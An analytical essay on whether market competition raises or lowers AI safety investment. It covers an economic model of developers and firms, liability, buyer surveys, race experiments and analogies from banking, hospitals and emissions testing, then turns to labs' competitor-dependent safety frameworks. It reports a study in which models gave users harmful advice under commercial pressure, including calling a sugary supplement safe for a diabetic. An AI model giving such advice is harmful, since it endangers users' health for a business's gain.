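A travel agency that puts an AI chatbot on its website has a reason to pay for a safer one, because it may lose business or be fined if the chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. Tsoy (2026) starts from this example in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* and reaches a more hopeful conclusion about competition than most of the race models. Tsoy finds that competing firms that use AI generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profit.

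### One developer and several competing firms

In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies several competing firms, in four steps.

1. The developer decides how much safety data to train its AI on.
2. Each firm bargains with the developer over an access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and prices settle where customers buy all of it. Economists call this Cournot competition.

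AI lowers a firm's production costs but causes accidents, which cost the firm money. With *n* units of safety data from the developer and *k* of its own, the firm's cost per unit sold is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

The first term is the cost that remains no matter how much safety data the firm has. The second is the avoidable cost of accidents. The sum in brackets is the firm's safety level.

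| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Number of competing firms | 4 |
| *γ* | Similarity of their products, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 |
| *M* | Number of consumers | 330,000 |
| *b* | Avoidable accident cost per sale at safety level 1 | 0.01 |
| *β* | How quickly that cost falls with more data | 1 |
| *ρ* | How well the developer's data carry over to a firm's own task | 0.5 |
| *λ* | A firm's cost per unit of safety data | 1 |
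| *λ*ₚ | The developer's cost per unit of safety data | 0.1 |
| *φ* | The developer's share of the gain from each deal | 0.5 |

The unit of money is the most that any consumer would pay for one unit of a product. Apart from avoidable accidents, a unit costs 0.12 to produce, including the cost of running the AI. Each firm then sells *q* = 0.2 units per consumer, or 66,000 in all. If a firm's cost per unit falls, its profit rises at the rate

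*A* = 2(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))*Mq* / [(2 − *γ*)(2 + *γ*(*m* − 1))],

which is 90,000 here. The firm chooses the safety level (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*)), or √(0.01 × 90,000) = 30.

Suppose one firm's extra safety data cut its cost by 0.001 a unit. The firm would save 66 on what it already sells. Its rivals would also produce less in response, which would keep its price higher and earn it another 24. Its total gain would be 90, but each of its three rivals would lose 20. If all four firms made the same cut, each would gain only 90 − 60 = 30. Firms that decided jointly would count only that gain of 30 and, with the developer's contribution unchanged, choose a level of 17.3. Competing firms choose a level of 30 because each also counts the gain that comes at its rivals' expense, which economists call business stealing.

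Lower costs also benefit consumers by reducing prices. When Tsoy adds this benefit to the industry's profit, the best level is 28.5, so competing firms slightly overspend. But this calculation leaves out the harm that consumers suffer in accidents, which an appendix to the paper shows how to include. The competing firms' level of 30 is too low if more data could prevent all of that harm and the uncompensated part exceeds about 14% of the firms' own avoidable accident costs.

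The developer invests less than would be best for it and the firms together, because its fees recover only half of what its data save the firms. In the example, the data save each of the four firms from buying √*n* units of its own, or 4√*n* in total. The developer's own gain, 2√*n* − 0.1*n*, is highest when *n* is 100, while the joint gain, 4√*n* − 0.1*n*, is highest at 400. The firms would gain by jointly paying the developer to do more, but each negotiates its own fee. A developer that charged by the token would invest only about 54, because token fees raise the cost of each unit of output and so reduce how much the firms produce.

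In this example, the underinvestment only raises the industry's safety costs, from 80 to about 90. It doesn't make the firms' products less safe, because each firm tops up to 30 whatever the developer does. It would lower safety if the firms added no data of their own.

### More rivals, or closer ones

Firms that spend more on safety than would maximise industry profit may still spend less as rivals are added. With the other values unchanged, each firm's safety level is 35 with two firms, 30 with four and 24 with eight. The level falls because each firm sells less and so has fewer units over which to spread the cost of its safety data. With sixteen firms, the developer has so many clients that it supplies all the data itself, and the level stops falling.

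Making products more alike has a smaller and less regular effect. With four firms, the level falls from 34 when *γ* is 0.2 to 30 when *γ* is about 0.78, then rises very slightly. Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Markets, torts and social inefficiency*, had found both patterns for ordinary products. More firms lowered each firm's safety effort, while closer substitutes first lowered it and then raised it as business stealing grew stronger. They also warned that the result is less favourable when firms compete on price, because rivals cut their prices when a firm makes its product safer. Developers sell subscriptions and tokens at posted prices, so this probably applies to them, though less when a shortage of chips limits how many customers each can serve.

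Tsoy acknowledges that the model covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, but excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that the firms are alike, that AI does not let one of them drive out the rest, and that there is only one developer. The single-developer assumption matters most for antitrust cases about AI labs.

An appendix sketches a version with several developers. They first pair up with firms, at random in the simplest case, and a firm can then threaten to switch. Tsoy concludes that the threat lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. Switching has to be costly, since otherwise price competition would eliminate developers' profits and drive them out of the market. Because the pairing comes before the investment, a developer can't win customers by being safer, so this version doesn't test whether competition between labs rewards safety.

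The conclusion also seems to assume that each developer keeps the same number of clients. If two developers served two firms each, then under the formula each developer would invest 25, instead of one investing 100. The firms would again make up the difference, at a total cost of about 105 instead of 90. Open-weight models are likewise mainly a bargaining threat, but a firm that adopted one would lose the benefit of the developer's further safety work.

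### The marginal buyer

Under some conditions, the number of competitors makes no difference to safety. Daughety and Reinganum (2016), in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, set out this traditional result, which assumes that buyers know the risk and that both the harm and the cost of preventing it are proportional to sales. Suppose a check costs $1 and prevents $3 of expected harm per subscriber. Subscribers will pay $3 more for a service that includes it, so a monopolist adds it as readily as a competitive firm. Antitrust authorities could then ignore product safety. The result fails when the cost of safety is largely fixed, as it is for AI safety research and much testing.

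It can also fail when buyers value safety differently. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a monopolist may provide too much quality or too little, because the price it can charge depends on the marginal buyer, who is almost indifferent about buying. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 per subscriber. If the marginal subscriber uses a chatbot for recipes and values the safeguard at $1, the monopolist leaves it out, even if the average subscriber values it at $5. If the marginal subscriber values it at $3 and the average one at $1.50, the monopolist adds it, even though it isn't worth its cost.

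*Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2020) studies products whose keenest users also have the most accidents. If those users still gain the most from the product after allowing for accidents, the firm disclaims liability and spends too little on safety. If they gain the least, they are the marginal buyers, and the firm accepts liability and invests efficiently. Chatbots probably resemble the first case, since people who rely on one for medical or legal questions have more to gain from accuracy than casual users do.

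All this assumes that buyers can judge safety before they pay. Daughety and Reinganum note that if buyers can't, and the firm isn't liable, the firm will spend nothing on safety and sensible buyers will expect this. Reputation can restore some incentive, because buyers can leave after an accident. But Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, find that a firm gains less from keeping a good reputation when competing products become more alike. One likely reason is that thin margins make each customer less valuable to keep. Closer competition may therefore encourage the kinds of safety that buyers can inspect in advance and discourage the kinds they can judge only after an accident.

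### Who bears the harm

| Who bears the harm | Examples | What can make the developer pay |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | Unreliable answers, leaks of the buyer's data | Lost sales, penalties in contracts |
| Third parties who can be identified | A firm whose systems another firm's AI agent damages | Lawsuits, against the developer or its customer |
| The public at large | Victims of a pathogen made with AI help | Very little, unless a regulator steps in |

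Competition can reward developers for protecting buyers. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that firms would often make their products safer even without liability, because unsafe products may lose sales. They consider the case for product liability weak for a wide range of products, but they treat harm to people who aren't customers separately.

When a business buys the AI, however, its customers may be the ones harmed. In experiments for *The Missing Red Line* (2026), models that behaved safely at first gave users harmful advice under commercial pressure. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, told a user with diabetes that a sugary supplement was "perfectly safe". Most of the models gave harmful advice at least as readily when the stakes were higher. A business that profits from such advice has no reason to pay for a safer model unless it expects complaints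 or lawsuits. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model tested that had no severe failures, so a business that cared about safety had a better option.

Market pressure does even less to protect third parties. Daughety and Reinganum point out that buyers can reduce what they will pay by the losses they expect to suffer, but third parties aren't paying for the product. They cite petrol that leaked from filling stations' storage tanks into the water table near some fifty American communities. The stations' customers were not harmed, so they had little reason to buy elsewhere.

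Lawsuits can give developers the missing incentive to invest in safety, even when someone else is sued. Hay and Spier show that users who must pay for harm to others, and can afford to, will demand safer products. If users can't afford the full amount, the manufacturer should cover the shortfall. A bank whose AI agent damages another company's systems can probably pay, but a teenager who uses a chatbot to make fake intimate images of a classmate cannot.

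Tsoy finds that if a law only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the developer, the developer passes the cost back through higher fees and nobody's safety spending changes. Adding new liability usually does raise safety spending. In the example, doubling the avoidable cost of accidents raises the safety level from 30 to about 42. If most accidents were unavoidable, though, the extra liability could shrink the business so much that safety spending fell.

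Daughety and Reinganum identify another exception. Suppose 10% more safety effort cuts a firm's liability to strangers per sale by 2% but attracts 5% more customers. Its total liability to strangers rises, so when each sale puts more strangers at risk, the firm spends less on safety and sells less. If the same effort cut liability per sale by 8%, the firm would spend more on safety.

Courts also have to establish who caused the harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers, application builders, businesses and users share responsibility for what an AI system does, and that victims may struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice. They expect weaker incentives for safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

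Harm to the public at large often has all three features, and it can also exceed what any company could pay. A developer worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could cover at most a tenth of it, so even full legal liability would give it little reason to choose a $1 trillion risk over a $5 trillion one. The ideal level of liability in Choi and colleagues' model is useful only if the firm can pay it. Adding competitors doesn't solve this problem either. Daughety and Reinganum find that when the fixed cost of safety is close to zero and strangers bear uncompensated losses, firms provide too little safety regardless of how many firms there are or how similar their products are.

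Customers pay for some protection of the public without intending to. A bank that buys a chatbot designed to resist manipulation helps fund methods that may also hinder someone seeking instructions for a weapon. But the developer can sell strict settings to the bank and looser ones to other customers, so it doesn't have to apply that protection everywhere.

### What business customers pay for

Surveys suggest that business customers care about safety, though the term usually includes data security. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Organisations most often gave security and safety as a reason for changing models (46%), followed by price (44%) and performance (42%). Yet Menlo attributed part of Anthropic's market share gain that year to companies moving from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5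 Sonnet when Sonnet became the leading model, which is a performance reason.

The ranking changes when people may give only one answer. Gartner's poll *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority* asked 70 people to choose a priority other than cost, and 36% chose performance and accuracy, 29% ease of integration, and 23% data privacy and security. Many buyers may treat security as a minimum requirement and choose among the products that meet it on other grounds. That would reward a developer for reaching the minimum but not for exceeding it.

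Some customers describe safety as a reason for their choice. In VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature*, an engineering director at the security company Palo Alto Networks said that Anthropic had prioritised safety and security much more than others. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that 44% of the large companies it surveyed were using Anthropic's models in production, compared with 78% for OpenAI's, and that Anthropic was gaining fastest. Those figures are equally consistent with demand for safety and demand for a better coding model.

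Customers' stated reasons also don't show how much they would pay for safety. Better evidence would come from bids that a developer lost because it failed a security review, or from what customers paid for otherwise similar models before and after a breach. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models cost much more than open ones with similar test scores. That premium might include some payment for safety, but it could equally reflect convenience or abilities that the tests missed.

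### Safety as a market boundary

If enough customers refuse to replace a safe model with an unsafe one, the two belong in different markets. Suppose hospitals and banks buy only models whose security an outside firm has audited, and one company sells all of those models. If hospitals and banks make up nearly all of its business and have no alternative, the company could profitably raise its price by 5%, so audited models are a separate market.

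Counting only audited models as the market can make a careful developer look dominant. If audited models account for 40% of all sales to businesses, a developer that sells only audited models and has 20% of all sales has half of the narrower market, enough for a European court to presume dominance. The narrower market is a fair description of the hospitals' position, since they do have fewer suppliers to choose from. It would also matter in a merger. When two labs compete for hospitals by improving their security, each gains partly by taking customers from the other. If they merged, that part of the reward for better security would disappear.

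A market boundary drawn this way would reflect the security and accuracy that buyers check, but would barely reflect safeguards against using AI to create pathogens, which customers seldom notice and sometimes dislike.

Liability can also change the market's boundary. *The Influence of Product Liability* models firms that sell products of differing safety to buyers who would suffer different amounts of harm. In the model, when firms bear more of the losses, they make safer products, but buyers care less about safety and some switch suppliers. A hospital that could count on full compensation for a data leak would have less reason to insist on an audited model, so unaudited models would become closer substitutes. An authority that had defined a separate market for audited models might then have to widen it.

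## What experiments and other industries show about competition and safety

In models of AI races, people cut corners on safety when a rival does. Few researchers have tested this assumption in experiments where people compete, and studies of real competition come from older industries. Competition made products safer in some of those industries and more dangerous in others.

### A race game with people and with language models

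In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. Safe development cost one unit of money a round, which the payoffs below already include.

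| Player's choice | Steps forward | Earns if the rival plays safe | Earns if the rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Winners and tied players then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%.

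Of the 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people. From the second round on, they played unsafe 64% of the time under the 10% cap and 56% under both the 60% and 90% caps. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's taste for gambling would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, took significantly more risks than the other two.

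The size of the prize helps explain why a 90% cap deterred so few people. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules, two players who always play safe earn 59 each. If one of them plays unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4, with a 10% chance of losing it, for an expected payoff of about 99. This first-mover advantage is extreme because a tiny lead takes the whole prize. Under the 10% cap, two players who always play unsafe expect about 61 each, slightly more than if both play safe.

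Players often copied their rival. When a player had just played safe and the race was close, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds that the player would choose unsafe next by about 1.8, according to the fullest version of the main analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this analysis, and in the model they had planned, the same link fell just short of statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing unsafe by about 26%. That estimate is only just statistically significant, and is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to keep taking risks.

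Every player had one rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks with a rival than without one, or how a third company would change their behaviour. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) examined the effect of the number of companies, with language models as the players. The models' behaviour varied widely in the two-company game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people.

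Pham and colleagues then ran races with three, four and five companies, using two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of companies grew. They ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk cap, and the payoffs changed along with the number of companies. When everyone plays safe, each company earns 1 unit a round in a race of two but loses 0.2 in a race of five.

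The prompt affected unsafe play far more than the number of companies did. Changing the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Some models may also not follow the game well. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time.

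Neither experiment provides much evidence about how a real lab would behave. A person playing for £2 has no customers, regulators or staff who might resign, and a language model has nothing at stake. In both games, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on outsiders. The human experiment does make it plausible that one company's shortcuts encourage another's, but field data is needed to show whether competition has that effect on firms.

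### What a firm stands to lose

A bank that fails loses the profits it expected to earn in future years. Economists call the value of those profits the bank's charter value. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that growing competition had reduced American banks' charter values, which gave them less reason to avoid failure. Deposit insurance added to the problem, because the insurer covered depositors' losses and charged risky banks no more than safe ones.

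Suppose a bank can make a set of loans that is equally likely to earn it an extra $10 million or ruin it. If its charter is worth $4 million, the gamble earns the owners an average of $3 million (0.5 × $10 million − 0.5 × $4 million). If the charter is worth $20 million, the gamble loses them an average of $5 million, so they refuse it.

Keeley's 1988 draft used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley treated a high ratio of market value to book value as a sign of market power. Banks with higher ratios held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors with money at risk considered them safer. But good management could make a bank both valuable and safe, whatever its market power.

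Boyd and De Nicolò (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed the evidence on bank competition and risk and called it "mixed". They also described how less competition can make banks riskier. Banks with few rivals charge more interest, which gives borrowers a reason to choose riskier projects and so makes the banks' loans riskier. In a follow-up, Boyd, Jalal and De Nicolò studied about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 countries from 1993 to 2004. In both samples, banks facing more competition were less likely to fail.

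Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, showed that both mechanisms can operate at once. Lower interest rates make borrowers safer, but they also shrink the income a bank uses to cover losses on bad loans. In their model, the risk of failure generally falls as the first few competitors enter and rises again once there are many. Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2013), in *How Does Competition Affect Bank Risk-Taking?*, found some evidence of this pattern among Spanish banks when they measured competition by market concentration. When they measured banks' power over loan prices directly, the results supported Keeley. An antitrust authority could therefore reach different conclusions about the same banks depending on which measure it used.

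A firm can also become more cautious yet less safe. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model of the charter value hypothesis in which banks respond to competition by making safer loans, because thin margins bring them closer to failure. But the safer loans don't fully make up for the lost margin, so the banks still fail more often.

AI labs have something like a charter value. A lab that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars has a lot to lose from a disaster traced to it, and a remedy that sharply reduced its expected profits would weaken that deterrent. But a lab can also lose its position by being slow, which is seldom how a bank loses its charter, so the same expected profits also make a lab afraid of arriving second. Boyd and de Nicoló's mechanism has a weaker counterpart in AI. A business that pays a lot for its AI model might spend less on its own checks,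 but that link is less direct than the one between a loan's interest rate and a borrower's choice of project.

Customers who would bear the losses can put some pressure on companies to limit risk. *Stealing Deposits*, a study of American banks in the early twentieth century, finds strong evidence that deposit insurance increased risk by removing the pressure that depositors had put on uninsured banks. For dangerous misuse, most chatbot users are like insured depositors, because someone else would suffer the harm.

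Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits went with higher rates of accidents and incidents, especially among smaller carriers. A struggling airline may put off maintenance or hire less experienced staff. But poor safety might also reduce profits, because passengers may avoid an airline they consider unsafe.

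Accident rates kept falling after the United States deregulated fares and routes in 1978, in the middle of the period Rose studied, so her result doesn't mean that competition made flying more dangerous overall. The government had stopped protecting airlines from competition, but it still certified aircraft, licensed pilots and inspected maintenance. An AI lab would be most like Rose's weaker carriers if it were losing money and could not raise more from investors.

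### When the price can fall

England has tried hospital competition twice, with different rules on price. In 1991 the government separated the public hospitals of the National Health Service (NHS) from the health authorities and family doctors that paid for care. Hospitals had to compete for these buyers' contracts, partly on price. Patients paid nothing and had little say in where they went. Buyers could compare prices, but the government did not publish hospitals' death rates until 1999.

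*Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000) examined deaths within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack. It covered 202 hospital trusts in the three years to spring 1998 and measured competition by the number of trusts within half an hour's drive, relative to the local population. On average, 19% of the patients died. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition added 0.9 percentage points to that rate.

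The effect is small, about a fifth of the typical variation between hospitals. The estimate comes from comparing different places rather than tracking the same hospitals before and after a change. Competition is strongest in inner cities, where people tend to be poorer and sicker. Propper and colleagues adjusted for patients' ages and local unemployment, but such adjustments are seldom complete.

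Propper, Burgess and Gossage designed a better test in *Competition and Quality* (2003). Governments introduced competition between hospitals in 1991, promoted it until 1995, then played it down, and discouraged it after 1997. Hospitals with many neighbours therefore faced competitive pressure that rose and fell, while hospitals with few did not. The version published in 2008 reported that competition raised heart-attack deaths and shortened waiting times. Waiting times were public and politically important, and hospitals had apparently improved them at the expense of aspects of care that buyers could not see.

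In 2006 the NHS again introduced competition between hospitals, this time paying them a fixed price for each diagnosis and telling family doctors to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals with many nearby rivals to hospitals with few, before and after the change. According to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher where competition was strongest than where it was weakest, with no detectable increase in spending. Patients had also begun moving to hospitals with shorter waits, fewer infections and better survival records.

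People having a heart attack don't usually shop around, so hospitals that were competing for planned operations must have improved more generally. Better management is a likely reason, since a 2015 survey of English hospitals found better management practices where there was more competition. Something similar could happen in an AI lab, where the habits that make a product reliable, such as careful testing and good record-keeping, might also help engineers notice a dangerous fault. Competition is less likely to strengthen refusals of harmful requests, because those are separate features that can reduce the lab's sales.

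A fixed price did not improve all care, however. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that the same reform led hospitals with more rivals to reduce quality and lengthen waits for hip and knee replacements. They think this was probably because the official price didn't cover the cost, so hospitals didn't want to attract more of these patients. Similarly, if an AI company charges a flat monthly fee and people who use its chatbot for hours a day cost more than they pay, the company gains little from safety features that would attract more of them.

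The wider claim that hospital competition saves lives is still disputed. In 2019 the CMA, which later reviewed the AI partnerships, published a working paper on competition and patient harm that concluded competition ultimately benefits patients. The Health Foundation's *'Hospital mergers increase death and harm'?* (2019) replied that the CMA's analysis could not support that conclusion. An antitrust agency has an institutional interest in the answer, so it makes sense to check whether outside researchers find the same result.

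### When customers want less safety

American states that require vehicle emissions tests often let private garages do them. Drivers want to pass and other people breathe the exhaust, so drivers have a reason to prefer a lenient garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State, which limits what garages may charge for a test. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. New garages used leniency to win business.

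Garages do not open at random, so neighbourhoods with many of them may differ in other ways. But garages lose customers after failing their cars, which fits the explanation well. Carmakers have also harmed the public by colluding to hold back pollution technology, so a lack of competition does not guarantee clean air either.

When price controls prevent firms from competing by charging less, they compete by offering more of whatever customers value. After 2006, English patients wanted better care, and hospitals with more rivals provided it, at least for heart attacks. New York drivers wanted their cars to pass inspection, so garages competed by passing more of them.

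Some AI safeguards resemble the emissions test. A user refused by one chatbot can try another, as a driver can try another garage, and the people at risk from a dangerous answer have no say in the choice. But while every driver wants a pass, few chatbot users ask for anything dangerous. Most complaints about refusals come from people with harmless requests, so a developer can please them by making its safeguards more accurate, whereas a garage can please the owner of a dirty car only by breaking the rules.

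The closest parallel in AI may be the companies that test models for others. If a law required each lab to hire an outside evaluator of its choice, evaluators would depend on labs for business, as garages depend on drivers. A lab that disliked one evaluator's findings could hire another next time. Having more evaluators could then weaken the tests, unless a regulator assigned evaluators to labs or checked a sample of their work.

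### When being first is the prize

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the recognition. Teams deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which reports standard measures of each structure's quality. Researchers can therefore measure how careful the work was, which is rarely possible in a race.

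*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) estimated how much interest each protein structure was likely to attract before anyone had solved it. The more promising structures drew more competing teams, which finished sooner and produced worse results. To test whether this was because important proteins are harder to analyse, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The pattern was weaker among them. The paper put the cost of improving the poor structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971.

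In another paper, *Scooped!* (2025), Hill and Stein compared teams that had solved the same structure at about the same time. The losing paper still received 45% of the pair's citations, whereas the winner takes the whole prize in Fernández Domingos and Han's game. But when Hill and Stein surveyed structural biologists, they found that the scientists overestimated the penalty for coming second. Such beliefs can sustain a race after the reward for being first has shrunk. An order that made it easier to switch chatbots might therefore have little effect on release dates until developers saw late entrants winning customers.

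Hill and Stein's study of structural biologists provides perhaps the best evidence that rivals who fear coming second do hasty work. But the consequences of a mistake are very different for AI labs. Other biologists can refine a poor structure years later, and they can use the archive's quality scores to see which structures to treat with caution. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users have no comparable public score for how thoroughly its developer tested it.

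### How closely AI development matches

The table sets out the conditions under which each group of studies measured competition, or for airlines the profits that competition can reduce.

| Setting | Could buyers see safety or quality? | Could the price fall? | Who bore most of the harm? | Regulator's minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Large depositors, partly | Yes | Owners, insurers, the wider economy | Capital rules and supervision | Disputed |
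| Airlines | Crashes, but not maintenance | Yes, after 1978 | Passengers and crew | Strict | More accidents at less profitable airlines |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Waiting times, but not death rates | Yes | Patients | Professional and public oversight | Slightly more heart-attack deaths |
| English hospitals, after 2006 | Partly | No | Patients | Professional and public oversight | Fewer heart-attack deaths, worse hip and knee care |
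| Emissions tests | Leniency, which they wanted | Little, under a cap | The public | Strict on paper, hard to enforce | More lenient tests |
| Structural biology | Yes, after publication | No price | Other researchers | None, but public quality scores | Hastier, poorer work |

The market for AI models is closest to the English hospitals of the 1990s in how prices are set and what buyers can see. Developers can cut prices and have been doing so. Buyers can compare prices and test scores in minutes but can't easily tell how hard a developer looked for dangerous behaviour. Competition is therefore likely to favour speed, price and capability, as it favoured shorter waiting lists in the hospitals. The comparison fits less well for customers who can choose freely and spend more. NHS buyers had limited budgets, but many companies pay several times as much for a model that makes fewer errors, so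 a developer can earn back what it spends on reducing them.

No authority is likely to set prices for AI models, so the 2006 rules can't simply apply to AI. Publishing comparable safety results is more realistic and could help with faults that affect the buyer. It would help less with faults that affect only outsiders, since New York's drivers knew which garages were lenient and chose them to avoid a strict test.

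It is harder to find an industry where the possible harm is as large as it is in AI. A bad hospital or airline harms a limited number of people at a time. Banking is the only one of these industries in which one firm's failure can damage a whole economy, and economists still disagree about whether competition among banks raises or lowers that risk. A court could not use any of this evidence to calculate reliably how much a fifth frontier lab would change the chance of a catastrophe.

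AI differs most from aviation in the minimum safety standards that regulators enforce. Aviation authorities approve each type of airliner before it carries passengers, and airlines compete on everything else. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not require official approval before each release. Until some authority can stop an unsafe model from being released, the airlines' safety record after 1978 is weak evidence that labs can compete hard and stay safe.

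## What AI labs' conduct shows about competition and safety spending

AI labs write most of their own safety rules. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These documents set out which dangerous abilities a lab will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Most such measures are voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the pace of development can push labs to put speed ahead of managing risk. Labs usually announce and explain changes to their frameworks. The current frameworks at three of the leading labs refer to competitors.

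### Safeguards that depend on competitors

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it lower its safeguards in an area such as biology or hacking if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasons that a rival's unsafe release raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent less of the harm.

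Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of April 17, 2026), the company considers competitors when deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. If similar models are already public with few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also accept its own security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. Neither passage requires Google to make an announcement or to have stronger protections than its rivals. Google's reason is that some precautions protect society only if every relevant lab takes them.

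Anthropic made the largest change. It promised in its original policy of September 2023 to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem" in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one lab paused while others carried on. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

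The new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has such a model or soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
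- If all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The first commitment ties the time a lab will spend on safety to its lead over its rivals. An antitrust remedy that helped a competitor catch up could therefore end Anthropic's obligation to wait. The commitment may rarely apply, because labs keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know which case it is in.

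The OpenAI and Google clauses allow a lab to relax its safeguards if even one rival releases a capable model without proper safeguards, so the number of rivals matters. If each rival with a capable model has an independent 10% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three rivals and 57% with eight. More entry therefore makes it more likely that careful labs will be allowed to relax their safeguards, even if the average lab is as careful as before. The careless rival could be too small to matter in a merger case. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's limits the damage, because two labs with that condition could not keep undercutting each other.

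All this assumes that a lab can tell how much its release adds to the existing risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a new model with what is already available. A lab could honestly conclude that its release adds little risk without having measured it.

The clauses are good evidence that labs expect rivals to affect their own safety decisions, but weaker evidence that this has already happened. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It also had other reasons for rewriting its policy, including that fixed lists of safeguards had proved too rigid. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic notes that earlier versions already warned the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A company that wanted to save money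 would also have a reason to blame its competitors.

Outside reviewers have been critical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that every framework should commit the developer to pause when it can't achieve the necessary controls. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors.

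### Testing time, staff and compute

Labs do not regularly publish how long they test each model. *OpenAI paces the frontier*, a newsletter article, says that OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months of testing before releasing it in 2023. That is one model from a time when OpenAI was well ahead, so it can't establish a trend.

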